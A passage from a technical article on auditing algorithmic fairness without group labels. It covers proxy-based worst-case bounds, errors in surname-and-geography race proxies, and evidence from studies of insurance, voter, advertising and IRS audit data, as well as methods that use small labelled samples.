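Among the people in proxy group i who have the outcome, the number the model flags and the number it doesn't flag must each be at least the number of people the proxy wrongly put in that group. Otherwise, the worst case in the proof would need more misplaced people of one kind than exist.

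With D = U₀ − U₁, the gap between the true groups is then at most the larger of |B + C₀| and |B − C₁|, where

B = r₁a₁/(r₁ + D) − r₀a₀/(r₀ − D)

Cᵢ = Uᵢ · [1/(r₁ + D) + 1/(r₀ − D)].

B is the gap between the proxy groups, adjusted for their sizes, and the C terms account for people the proxy puts in the wrong group. The bound is tight because some populations reach it.

If the proxy makes equally many mistakes of both kinds, D is zero and the bound is the visible gap plus C. Suppose the proxy wrongly puts 1% of the population in each group, and the members of each proxy group who have the outcome make up 25% of the population. C is then 0.01 × (4 + 4) = 0.08, so if the visible gap is 0.03, the true gap is at most 0.11. If the outcome is ten times rarer, C rises to 0.80 and the bound is nearly useless. The assumption would then also require the model to flag between 40% and 60% of the people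 with the outcome in each proxy group.

Bharti and colleagues checked this assumption on several datasets. It failed for the false positive rate when they predicted whether people in California had public health insurance. Their proxy for sex was very accurate, but the model wrongly flagged so few people as having this insurance that the lower limit wasn't met.

On chest X-rays, where the sex proxy was wrong 2.3% of the time, one correction lowered the bound on the gap in true positive rates from about 0.10 to 0.06. The standard correction, which equalizes the rates between the proxy groups, had a higher bound but a smaller true gap. The model with the best guarantee therefore isn't necessarily the fairest, and a developer without sex labels could not tell that the standard correction had the smaller gap.

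### Assumptions that narrow the interval

The strongest common assumption is that membership and outcome are unrelated among people with the same X. It sets the hidden term to zero and reduces the interval to a single number. Kallus and colleagues consider this too unrealistic in most cases, because two datasets usually share few features, such as surname and address. The two datasets can't confirm the assumption. They can't refute it either, because r = p·q lies within the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits for any p and q.

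Another way to get a single number is to average over all the possibilities. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, simulated 25,000 audits, each with two predictive features and one protected attribute, all binary. For each audit, they generated thousands of joint distributions that fit the available data and calculated the gap between groups in each. The range of gaps always contained the true one, and the average gap was almost unbiased, with a mean error of −0.002.

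However, the standard deviation of that error was 0.151, so an individual estimate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The small mean error also may not carry over to real populations. Ramineni and colleagues drew their true populations at random, so errors in opposite directions would tend to balance. Real populations aren't random draws, and a lender's applicants may all deviate from the average in the same direction.

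A milder assumption is smoothness: the relationship between membership and outcome changes only gradually as X changes. For example, the relationship should be similar for people earning $40,000 and people earning $41,000. Kallus and colleagues found that this assumption helped somewhat in the mortgage data when income was the only shared feature. They could conclude that the approval rate for White applicants was higher than, or about the same as, the rate for Black applicants, but the size of any gap remained very uncertain.

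The two datasets can show that an auditor has assumed too much smoothness, because no joint distribution that meets the assumption will fit both, but they can't show that the true relationship is as smooth as the auditor assumes. In the mortgage test, Kallus and colleagues assumed the greatest smoothness that the data didn't refute, so an auditor who assumed less would have got a wider interval.

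Some methods assume a limit on how far the true group can differ from the proxy group. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness*, Wang, Guo and colleagues train models against the worst case within such a limit, and they warn that the results may be too conservative unless the limit is tight.

I find the assumption more informative when it is stated in terms of outcome rates. If members and outsiders with the same X differ in their outcome rate by at most δ, then by the covariance formula the hidden term in a cell is at most p(1 − p)δ, or (1 − p)δ per member. A calibrated model therefore stays within 0.05 per member if δ is at most 0.5 in the cell where p is 0.9, but at most 0.0625 in the cell where p is 0.2.

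In the benefits example, which has four cells, the measurable part of the bias is 0.042 per member and the hidden part is at most 0.39δ. To certify that the bias is at most 0.05, the auditor must therefore assume that δ is no more than about 0.02. For a limit of 0.10, the auditor must assume that δ is no more than 0.15. Both assumptions would be false, because the difference is as large as 0.27 in one cell. The true bias is only 0.05 because differences in opposite directions partly cancel.

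Nobody can verify a value of δ from the two datasets, but stating one shows readers what they must assume to accept the audit's conclusion. People who know how the benefit works can debate whether two claimants with the same file could differ by two percentage points or fifteen. Even a small sample that records features, group and outcome together can give evidence of the size or sign of the difference.

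The interval also narrows, with no assumption about the hidden term, if both datasets include more features that predict membership or the outcome, even if the model doesn't use them. Alternatively, someone could link the two datasets person by person, and the covariance could then be measured directly for everyone successfully linked. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* suggests privacy-preserving linkage, trusted third-party audits and partial identification as alternatives to relying on a proxy alone.

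## How the errors of real proxies distort an audit

Real proxies make systematic errors, which are often correlated with the outcome the auditor is studying. If the auditor substitutes the proxy's guesses for the missing group labels, these errors can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. The worst-case bound holds for any pattern of errors, but it depends on the proxy's overall error rate, which the developer usually measures on a different population than the auditor's.

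### Guessing race from a name and an address

The best-known race proxy in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on the racial make-up of each surname, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust them for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

The last term is the fraction of all people of that race who live in the area, and ∝ means the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies by P(first name | race).

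Suppose a state has 800,000 White residents, 200,000 Black residents and nobody else, and 30% of the people with a certain surname are Black. Someone with that surname lives in a neighbourhood with 1,000 White and 3,000 Black residents, which is 0.125% of the state's White population and 1.5% of its Black population. Multiplying the surname probability for each race by the share of that race living in the neighbourhood gives 0.7 × 0.00125 = 0.000875 for White and 0.3 × 0.015 = 0.0045 for Black, so the probability that this person is Black is 0.0045/0.005375, or 84%. If the person's first name is four times as common among White people, the probability falls to 56%. A hard proxy that assigns the most likely race would still classify the person as Black.

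American regulators relied on such proxies in a series of car-loan discrimination cases between 2013 and 2016, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* recounts. A 2023 draft rule in Colorado would have required life insurers to test their underwriting with BIFSG every year.

The formula assumes that names and areas are unrelated among people of the same race. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) gives several reasons to doubt this. For example, relatives often live near each other, and Indian and Chinese Americans, whom the census groups together as Asian, have different surnames and tend to live in different places. The proxy's errors also vary with race, because the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is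 Unobserved* (2024).

Marriage causes another pattern of errors. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared BIFSG's guesses with the self-reported race of more than 38 million voters in six states. The proxy correctly identified 65% of Asian men but 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women.

Some of the gap comes from women who take the surname of a husband of another race. Old voter files in North Carolina show women's previous surnames. Among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one, BIFSG identified 11% as Hispanic from the new surname and 51% from the old one. Women with the surname of a partner of another race also differ politically from other women of their own race, so the proxy's errors are related to the outcomes researchers want to compare.

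### Car insurance in North Carolina

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* measured how errors in proxy race affect an estimate of racial disparity. It linked the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with driving licences, who report their own race, to car insurance prices in 100 ZIP codes. Each voter's price is the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code, so premiums can differ by race only through age, gender and ZIP code.

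BIFSG assigned each voter to the most likely race and was right for 81% of voters. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than White voters did.

| Group | Gap by self-reported race | Gap expected from mixing alone | Gap by proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Others | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

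The middle column shows what would happen if everyone paid the average premium for their self-reported race. The people the proxy labels Black are 74% Black and 22% White, so on average they would pay $2.08 more than White voters. The people it labels White include some Black voters, so on average they would pay $0.37 more than White voters. The gap between the two labelled groups would be $1.71, about a third less than the true gap. The study proves that this mixing must reduce the overall variation between groups if, for every pair of groups, the proxy makes as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. It treats Black and White voters as approximately meeting this condition, although the proxy labelled 140,072 Black voters White and only 82,036 White voters Black.

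The real gap by proxy race was much larger, at $3.42, because both the proxy and the premium depend on location. The proxy is more likely to label a White voter Black in a heavily Black area, where premiums tend to be higher, and a Black voter White in a heavily White area, where they tend to be lower. A regulator using the proxy would wrongly flag a disparity for Black voters if the limit were $3 a month, and would miss the disparity for Asian voters if it were $2.

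For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code has beyond what the statewide share would predict, the proxy's count of Black voters minus the true count rises by about 22. The equivalent figure for White voters is 18. (The paper defines this error as the true count minus the proxy's, but its results match its own totals only if the subtraction is reversed, as it is here.) Adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment lowers the two figures to 18 and 13, so part of the pattern follows differences in wealth between neighbourhoods. The remaining errors still correlate with the part of the premiums that racial averages don't explain.

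As with decision rates, weighting each voter by the exact probability of membership would have avoided the distortion, because the premium depends only on recorded facts. Most outcomes in a calibration audit, however, also depend on unrecorded facts.

### When the proxy hides a disparity

In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) found that Black voters in North Carolina were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats. When they weighted voters by their BISG probabilities, the estimated gap was only 24.1 points.

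A made-up example shows why. In one neighbourhood, 82% of Black voters and 32% of White voters are Democrats, a gap of 50 points. Two surnames are equally common there. Black voters make up 90% of those with the first surname and 20% of those with the second, so 77% of voters with the first and 42% of voters with the second are Democrats. Weighting voters by these racial probabilities averages the two rates and gives 71% for Black voters and 46% for White voters, which halves the gap.

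McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE. It assumes that surname has no connection with the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the same recorded characteristics. If b and w are the true rates for Black and White voters, the example then gives two equations:

0.9b + 0.1w = 0.77

0.2b + 0.8w = 0.42.

Their solution is b = 0.82 and w = 0.32, the true rates. On the real data, the correction raised the estimated gap to 48.5 points. This is a large improvement, but it depends on the assumption about surnames, which fails for married women who take the name of a husband of another race. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the apparent gender gap in party registration among Asian voters. Using women's maiden names, or ignoring surnames they share with their partners, removed much of the bias.

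Audits of online advertising have a similar problem. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) studies a test in which an auditor targets two ads, such as a job ad and a neutral ad, at the same audience at the same time. If the platform shows the job ad to a smaller share of Black users than the neutral ad, its delivery algorithm is skewed. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor must choose an audience whose race is already known or guessed.

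They measured BISG's mistakes on 100,000 North Carolina voters and then simulated the ads. Of the people BISG labelled Black with a probability above 0.5, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled White, 14% were Black.

Suppose the platform shows the job ad to Black users at 0.8 times the normal rate and to everyone else at 1.2 times. With true labels and equal numbers of Black and White users, Black users would make up 40% of the job ad's viewers and 50% of the neutral ad's, a skew of 10 points. With these BISG labels, the measured skew is only 3.3 points. If the platform shows each ad about 650 times, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the auditor would detect the skew with true labels but miss it with BISG labels. In the simulations with an audience of 10,000, BISG labels hid skews for multipliers between about 0.74 and 0.92.

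Imana and colleagues prove that mistakes in the labels can only shrink the skew in this setting, not create one. They then correct the platform's totals for the known error rates, and so detect skews that the uncorrected test missed. Both results assume that the platform treats all Black users alike, whether or not BISG classifies them as Black, and treats all other users alike too. An algorithm that responds to neighbourhood, as the insurance premiums did, would violate this assumption, and the measured skew could then be too large.

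### When the reported error comes from another population

The worst-case bound requires only the correct err(ĝ) for the audited population, and none of these assumptions about surnames or neighbourhoods. The North Carolina insurance study reports enough counts to calculate err(ĝ) for each group.

| Group | Share | Members the proxy finds | Correct among those it assigns | Proxy error | Proxy error ÷ share |
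|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.669 | 91% | 86% | 0.159 | 0.24 |
| Black | 0.234 | 65% | 74% | 0.136 | 0.58 |
| Hispanic | 0.051 | 79% | 74% | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| Asian | 0.017 | 57% | 67% | 0.012 | 0.71 |
| Others | 0.030 | 13% | 20% | 0.041 | 1.40 |

Accuracy, the study's name for the fourth column, makes the proxy look better than it is for Black voters, because the proxy misses more than a third of them. The last column again gives the lowest possible per-member bound when F equals the proxy error. None of these bounds could certify an average error of 0.05 per member.

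These figures may not hold elsewhere. Both studies used North Carolina voters, but 26% of the people the proxy labelled Black in the insurance data were not Black, compared with 50% in the advertising study. They used different versions of the proxy, different rules for assigning race and different samples. An auditor who applied one study's error rate to the other would be badly wrong.

If the true proxy error is higher than the reported one, the size-weighted bound is too low by at most the difference, and by exactly the difference when F equals the proxy error. Dividing this shortfall by the group's share of the population gives the shortfall in the per-member bound. Underreporting the proxy error by 0.01 can therefore make the per-member bound too low by 0.02 for a group that makes up half the population, and by 0.50 for a group that makes up 2% of it.

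A change in the group's share is enough to cause this. The proxy error is

err(ĝ) = P(g) × (fraction of members missed) + (1 − P(g)) × (fraction of outsiders included).

The North Carolina proxy misses 43% of Asian voters and wrongly includes 0.49% of everyone else. In a population where the Asian share is twice as large, at 3.4%, the same two rates give a proxy error of 0.019. An auditor who reused the old figure of 0.012 would calculate a minimum bound of 0.36 per member instead of 0.57. An auditor who knows the group's share in the new population can avoid this mistake by asking the developer for both rates and recalculating the proxy error.

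The rates can also change. Dasanaike found that the gap in accuracy between Hispanic men and women was 2.5 points among voters aged 18 to 25 but 9.7 points among those aged 36 to 50, by which age most women who marry have done so. A developer who tested a proxy on students would probably underestimate its error among middle-aged benefit claimants.

*P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing models from outside, proves that measuring a model's fairness on the wrong population can produce an error proportional to the total variation distance between that population and the right one. This distance is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any event. A mistake by the proxy is an event, so err(ĝ) can differ between the populations by at most this distance. But even a distance of 0.01 is too large for a group with a share of 0.02, because err(ĝ) could then differ by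 half the group's share.

If the two populations differ only in how common each kind of file is, the developer can reweight the reference sample to match the audit sample and measure the proxy's error again. This fails if people with the same file are more likely to be members in one population than in the other, and the auditor can't check that without group labels. An auditor who knows the group's true share can partly check the measured error, because the true error must be at least the difference between that share and the share the proxy assigns to the group. For Black voters in North Carolina, these shares are 0.234 and 0.205, so any estimate of the error below 0.029 must be wrong. The true error is 0.136, so an estimate can pass this check and still be far too low.

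### Estimating the error from three weak proxies

An auditor might instead estimate a proxy's error on the audited population itself by comparing several proxies. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with three proxies, none of which has to be very accurate.

Suppose three yes-or-no proxies have the same two error rates and, among people of the same true group, err independently. Each person gets zero, one, two or three yes votes. The frequencies of these four outcomes add up to 1, so they provide three independent equations for three unknowns: the group's share, the fraction of members a proxy misses and the fraction of outsiders it includes. Two proxies would give only two equations. The auditor solves for the error rates and uses them to undo the mixing of the groups, much as BIRDiE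 does with surnames.

Each proxy must also be better than random guessing. For two groups, this means its two error rates must add up to less than 1.

This method would not require borrowing err(ĝ) from another population, but it needs proxies that make independent mistakes, and these are hard to find. Every proxy that uses surnames may misclassify a Black person whose surname is common among White people. Proxies that share their mistakes agree too often, and the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. With three copies of the same proxy, it would estimate an error of zero. A worst-case bound that used this estimate would be too low.

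Zhu and colleagues tested the correction on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants and whether they reoffended, using three proxies that predicted race from names and were right 69% of the time on average. They measured the gap between groups in how often a model predicted reoffending. Using the proxies directly gave an estimate that was off by 41% to 51% of the true gap, depending on the model. The correction reduced this to between 11% and 31% with one set of error rates for everyone. With separate rates for each predicted outcome, as recommended in theory, most of the estimates were still off by more than a third, probably because the proxies' errors weren't independent within these smaller samples.

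The method did better on a set of celebrity photographs, where two of the three proxies were synthetic and random mistakes were added to make the proxies weaker. Even with proxies that were right only 58% of the time, the error fell from 78% of the true gap to 20% or less. The mistakes were largely independent by design, and an auditor has to show that this independence holds for proxies built from real records. The added noise also protects privacy, an advantage over BIFSG, because a guess that is wrong 42% of the time reveals little about any one person.

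### Training a proxy for a later audit

A proxy can also be useful without being good at classifying people. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* trains a soft proxy to give the right group averages for models that other people will build later. If h is one of these models and z is true membership, the proxy ẑ must satisfy

E[ẑ · 1{h is wrong}] / E[ẑ] ≈ E[z · 1{h is wrong}] / E[z].

The right-hand side is the model's error rate in the true group. In the example of 10,000 benefit requests, staff make 1,200 mistakes, 300 of them about the group's 1,000 members. A soft proxy meets the condition if its values add up to 1,000 over all requests and to 300 over the mistakes. It then gives the correct error rate of 30%, even if it never gives anyone a probability above one half. In that case, a hard proxy made from it by choosing the more likely answer would put nobody in the group, and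 the worst-case bound would be useless.

The condition must hold for every model that a later developer might choose, so the proxy's trainer has to know where those models could go wrong. The paper gives two ways to meet this requirement. In the first, the trainer has features, group labels and outcomes for the same people, on a sample of tasks similar to the ones that later developers will work on. In the second, the trainer assumes that some rule in a limited class produced the outcomes, and trains the proxy to work for every rule in that class.

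An auditor with two separate datasets usually can't use the first approach, because the reference sample has no outcomes. The second approach depends on an assumption about how outcomes arise, which could be reasonable for labelling clear photographs but is hard to defend for fraud. The paper proves that a perfect proxy exists if membership and outcome are unrelated among people with the same features, and that a perfect proxy always exists when the audit is for parity in decisions.

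### What an audit should disclose

Tomar proposes a nine-item reporting standard for audits that use incomplete demographic data to compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one.

| Question | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Every method considered; the rule for choosing between them; which methods gave identical predictions |
| How large is the effect compared with chance? | How often the result changes on a rerun with full labels; how many labels were available; whether some groups lost more labels than others |
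| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between intersectional groups; accuracy in the worst-off group; which group that is, and how often it changes between reruns |

Audits can be unstable even with complete data. In Tomar's experiments on American census data, hiding some or all of the group labels changed which method the audit recommended in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label but a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people, changed the recommendation 54% of the time. Without the rerun for comparison, a reader would wrongly attribute ordinary instability to the missing labels.

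Missing labels may still cause harm. Tomar hid the labels only while correcting the models and making predictions, then used the complete labels to evaluate the results and choose a method. DWP doesn't have complete labels on race for either stage. The experiments also simulated the missing labels. Nobody has yet tested the standard with the officials who would read the reports.

Some of the nine items already have legal force. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, requires published audits to include results for intersectional groups and the number of people whose demographic category is unknown. Its rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Asian voters in the North Carolina study would fall below that limit, even though there were 31,452 of them.

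The standard doesn't cover a proxy's own errors, so the report on a proxy audit should also give, for each group, the fraction of members the proxy misses and the fraction of outsiders it includes, along with when and on whom the developer measured both fractions. It should also state the group's share of the audited population and how the auditor knows it. With these figures, a reader could recalculate the bound for a different share, or find how much larger the proxy error would have to be before the model no longer passed.

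## What a small labelled sample or no proxy can offer

An auditor can bound a model's error in a hidden group without any proxy, because the model's overall error puts an upper limit on it. The auditor can also ask a sample of people which group they belong to. Either approach can give a tighter bound than a proxy, depending on how accurate the model is, how large the group is and how many people answer.

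### A ceiling from the overall error rate

Suppose a model is wrong about 1% of people, and a group makes up 5% of the population. Even if every mistake falls on a member of the group, the model is wrong about only 20% of them. In general,

group's error rate ≤ overall error rate / P(g).

An auditor can compute a ceiling on the group's error rate from outcomes and the group's share, without any information about who the members are. This ceiling is useless for the benefits model. Staff who treat every score of 0.80 as fraud make 1,200 mistakes, and the group has 1,000 members, so every member could be among them and the ceiling is 100%. The true rate is 30%. With the proxy and a count of the members it misses, the ceiling was 47.5%.

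A more accurate model can reverse this result. The proxy for Black women in the Californian income data misclassified 2.69% of people, and the group makes up 2.22% of the data. If a model were wrong about 1% of people, the overall error alone would cap the group's error rate at 0.01/0.0222, or 45%. The simple proxy bound would be at least √(0.01 × 0.0269)/0.0222, or 74%, even if the model made no mistakes in the proxy group. Whenever the proxy is wrong more often than the model, the auditor gets a tighter bound by ignoring the proxy.

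### Averaging the worst predicted losses

The ceiling allows for a group that contains all the model's mistakes. If mistakes are hard to predict from recorded facts, no group defined by those facts can be that bad. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, turn this into a tighter limit. The auditor chooses some recorded attributes Z, predicts each person's loss from them, and averages the predictions over the worst-off fraction α of the population. With μ(Z) for the expected loss of people with attributes Z, the result is

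W(α) = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α }.

The best η is the cutoff between the worst-off fraction and everyone else. Setting η to zero gives the earlier ceiling, the overall loss divided by α.

The auditor observes losses but not expected losses, so the method fits a model of expected loss on one part of the data, averages its predictions on another part, and corrects for that model's errors. Li and colleagues tried it on models that predict warfarin doses for 4,788 patients. They looked at groups of 5% or more because the smallest racial group aged 50 or over made up 5% of the patients. The loss in the worst 5% was up to six times the average, compared with the simple ceiling of 20 times.

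This limit covers every large enough group that the chosen attributes define, including intersections nobody listed. It covers a hidden group only if errors are no more common, on average, among its members than among other people with the same attributes. In the benefits example, staff are wrong on 10% of requests scored 0.10 and 20% of those scored 0.80. If Z is the score, the worst 1,000 requests all have high scores, and the limit is 20%. Including the proxy's answer in Z raises the limit to 26%. Both figures are below the group's true error rate of 30%, because errors are more common among members than among outsiders with the same score and proxy answer.

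To cover every possible group, the auditor has to include the outcome in Z along with all the model's inputs. The loss is then known exactly for each person, and for right-or-wrong decisions the limit goes back up to the simple ceiling. The limit can still be informative about bias. In the example, the 1,000 most underestimated requests are the 800 frauds scored 0.10 and 200 of the frauds scored 0.80, so no group of 1,000 can have a bias above 0.76 per member, compared with the simple proxy bound of 0.54.

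The worst-case average can also help a developer choose between models. Li and colleagues compared four satellite-image classifiers, each about 60% accurate on images up to 2013. The classifier with the best worst-case results was also the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018. Its accuracy in Africa was 38%, compared with 31% to 33% for the others. A developer choosing by average loss would have picked a different model.

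In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) apply a similar idea to training. A second model learns which combinations of features and outcomes the first one gets wrong, and those cases then count more in training. On three datasets, this improved how well the model ranked cases in its worst group. The method protects only groups that the second model can pick out from features and outcomes. An older method, distributionally robust optimisation, protects any set of cases above a minimum size, but it can concentrate on mislabelled or random cases. Neither method gives an auditor a certificate, and the gains may not be dependable. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several methods on patient data and found that none consistently beat ordinary training.

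### Asking people for their group

The number of labelled members an auditor needs for a direct estimate follows from the usual formula for a proportion. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, it is

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.

The 0.25 is the variance when the error rate is 50%, where the variance is largest. If the error rate is near 20%, about 246 members are enough. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many members.

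Finding 384 members of a small group by random sampling is expensive. The last column allows for people who don't answer.

| Group share | People needed if everyone answers | People to ask if 70% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 3,840 | 5,490 |
| 5% | 7,680 | 11,000 |
| 2.22% (Black women in the Californian data) | 17,300 | 24,700 |
| 0.66% (American Indians in the same data) | 58,200 | 83,200 |

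The auditor also needs outcomes for the same people, which adds expense when someone has to review a case to learn its outcome, as at DWP.

Even a proxy whose worst-case bound is vacuous can reduce the number of people an auditor needs to survey. In the earlier example, the proxy picks out 300 people in 10,000, of whom 120 are Black women, and misses another 100. Black women are therefore 2.2% of the population, and a simple random sample would need about 17,500 people. If the auditor knows what fraction of members the proxy misses, sampling about 1,800 people from the proxy group and 9,200 from everyone else gives the same margin. Most of this smaller sample is needed to find the members the proxy missed.

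Asking more people doesn't fix the bias from refusals. Suppose 70% of a group's members answer, and the model is wrong about 20% of those who do. The group's error rate could then be anywhere from 14%, if the model is right about everyone who refused, to 44%, if it is wrong about all of them. To report 20% for the whole group, an auditor has to assume that the model's error rate is the same for people who refused as for those who answered.

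Some companies do run such surveys. Following recommendations from civil rights groups, Meta began working with the polling company YouGov to ask users about their race outside Meta's platforms, using cryptographic tools to protect their answers (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*).

### Bounding many groups at once

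The figure of 384 is for one group. With separate 95% intervals for 50 groups, two or three would miss the true value by chance, on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk equally among the groups, which would raise the requirement from 384 members per group to about 1,080.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the bootstrap to estimate sampling error. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit sample, with replacement, and calculates how far each group's error rate moves from its original estimate. After rescaling these movements for group size, the auditor records the largest. The auditor repeats this several hundred times and uses the 95th percentile of the recorded values to set the margins for all the groups. In large samples, the resulting bounds all hold simultaneously with 95% probability.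 The error rates of overlapping groups tend to move together, so the margins can be smaller than those from a Bonferroni correction.

Without rescaling, very small groups would determine every group's margin, because an estimate from three people can be far off. Weighting heavily by group size prevents this but makes the bounds useless for all but the largest groups. Cherian and Candès use a scale that makes the margin proportional to 1/√(number of members) for groups above a chosen share, which was 1% in their examples. The method also works for some infinite collections of groups, such as every possible age range.

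In simulations of the bounds with a target of 90% confidence, all the bounds held in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 cases, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600. An auditor with a small sample should therefore allow a little extra margin.

Cherian and Candès use this strict standard to certify that a model performs adequately for a group. When flagging groups with problems, they limit only the expected fraction of false flags, because a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate. On the COMPAS data about defendants, they checked dozens of combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates at least five points above average. They flagged young Black defendants and nearly every other group under 25, an age pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

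### Bracketing a gap with two estimates

Elzayn, Black and colleagues combine a small labelled sample with a soft proxy for everyone else. Their target is the gap between members and non-members in some average, such as the rate of wrong decisions. They calculate it in two ways from p, the proxy's probability that a person is a member:

- The weighted estimate gives each person a weight of p in the members' average and 1 − p in the outsiders' average.
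- The regression estimate fits a straight line to people's losses against p. Its slope is the predicted difference between a certain member and a certain outsider.

With L for the loss and g for true membership, they prove that in large samples

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(L, g | p)] / Var(g)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(L, p | g)] / Var(p).

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same proxy probability, members tend to have higher losses than non-members. The second is positive if, among people in the same true group, losses tend to rise with the proxy probability. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate too high, so the true gap lies between them. When both are negative, the weighted estimate is too high and the regression estimate too low, and the true gap still lies between them. If the signs differ,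 both estimates err in the same direction, so the true gap lies outside the range between them.

Two earlier examples show the extremes. When party membership had no connection with surname among voters of the same race, the true gap was 50 points. Regression would have given 50, while weighting gave 25. When a lender approved everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the true gap was 40 points. Weighting gave 40, while regression would have given an impossible 250.

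In the benefits example, 73% of the people in the proxy group are members, compared with 2.2% of the people outside it. Using these two probabilities as p gives a bracket of 11 to 21 points for the gap in error rates, and the true gap is 20. The same conditions bracket the group's own error rate between 22% and 31%. The bracket for bias is 0.028 to 0.052 per member, and the true value is 0.05. The best limit on bias from two separate datasets was 0.22.

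The labelled sample has to be large enough to establish the signs of both covariances. In the benefits example, a random sample of 1,500 requests would probably confirm the first sign, but the second covariance is so close to zero that confirming its sign would take around 100,000 labelled requests. If the test is inconclusive, the bracket may still be correct, but the auditor can't certify it.

The method also handles one group at a time and requires the proxy's probabilities to be calibrated in the audited population. A labelled sample can help recalibrate the proxy.

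Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on models that predict voter turnout in six southern states, with 150,000 voters per state and race labels for 1,500 of them. The brackets contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and nearly always showed which group had the higher rate. They were on average 3.8 times, and up to 5.5 times, narrower than the limits of Kallus and colleagues, which use no joint data on group and outcome. On COMPAS, with half of 1,226 defendants labelled, the brackets were 1.7 times narrower on average.

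This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the labelled voters alone could have given an estimate. Kallus and colleagues' limits ran from about −50 to 50 points, so a range 3.8 times narrower is still about 26 points wide. If a quarter of the 1,500 labelled voters were Black, an estimate of the gap in predicted turnout from those 1,500 alone would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

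The labels were more useful for training. Elzayn and colleagues trained models to keep the regression estimate below a target while enforcing the sign conditions on the labelled sample. In each of 12 experiments on Florida voters, the resulting models met the target on new data, and models trained only on the labelled voters did not.

### Tax audits in the United States

The bracket is most useful when the labelled people aren't a random sample of the audited population. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used it in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* to study whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers used a proxy based on names and neighbourhoods. Their data covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

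| | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers audited | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| Regression estimate | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 | 4.7 |

To check the signs, they matched taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both covariances were clearly positive among the roughly 1.6 million matched taxpayers. Differences in marriage and income could explain this. Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, a difference that names and addresses only partly reveal, and unmarried people who claim credits for children may face more audits. Black Americans with more distinctively Black names also tend to have lower incomes, and audits are more common at some lower incomes.

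Voters in one state don't represent the whole country, but the signs of the covariances seem to generalize better than the size of the gap. The gap measured directly among the matched taxpayers was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after reweighting them to resemble the national population. Both covariances were positive with or without reweighting, and tests in six other states gave similar results. Without an assumption about the signs, the limits on the gap were too wide to show whether Black taxpayers faced more audits or fewer.

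The quality of the proxy determines the width of the bracket. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the regression estimate divided by the weighted one equals Var(g)/Var(p), which would be 1 for a perfect proxy. The ratio was about 1.7 with the full proxy. With neighbourhood alone it rose to 2.5, and the bracket widened to 0.70–1.74 points. More labels can narrow this kind of bracket only by making a better proxy possible.

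The conditions can hold for a whole population but fail for a subgroup. Most of the gap came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. For them, both covariances were positive and the bracket was 1.95 to 2.89 points. Among people who didn't claim it, the second covariance was indistinguishable from zero. Their national bracket was 0.10 to 0.18 points, but their gap measured directly in North Carolina was 0.20. An auditor therefore has to repeat the sign test for each subgroup.

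The study also found that the gap likely arises because the main programme for auditing people who claim this credit targets overclaimed credits rather than the largest total underpayments. In simulations based on random audits, selecting claimants by total underpayment led to lower audit rates for Black claimants than for others. A worst-case bound on the gap could not have prompted this investigation, because it would have been consistent with no gap.

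### Cost, assumptions and tightness

The table applies each method to staff decisions in the benefits example, where the group's true error rate is 30%. All the methods need inputs and outcomes, and the second column lists what else each one requires.

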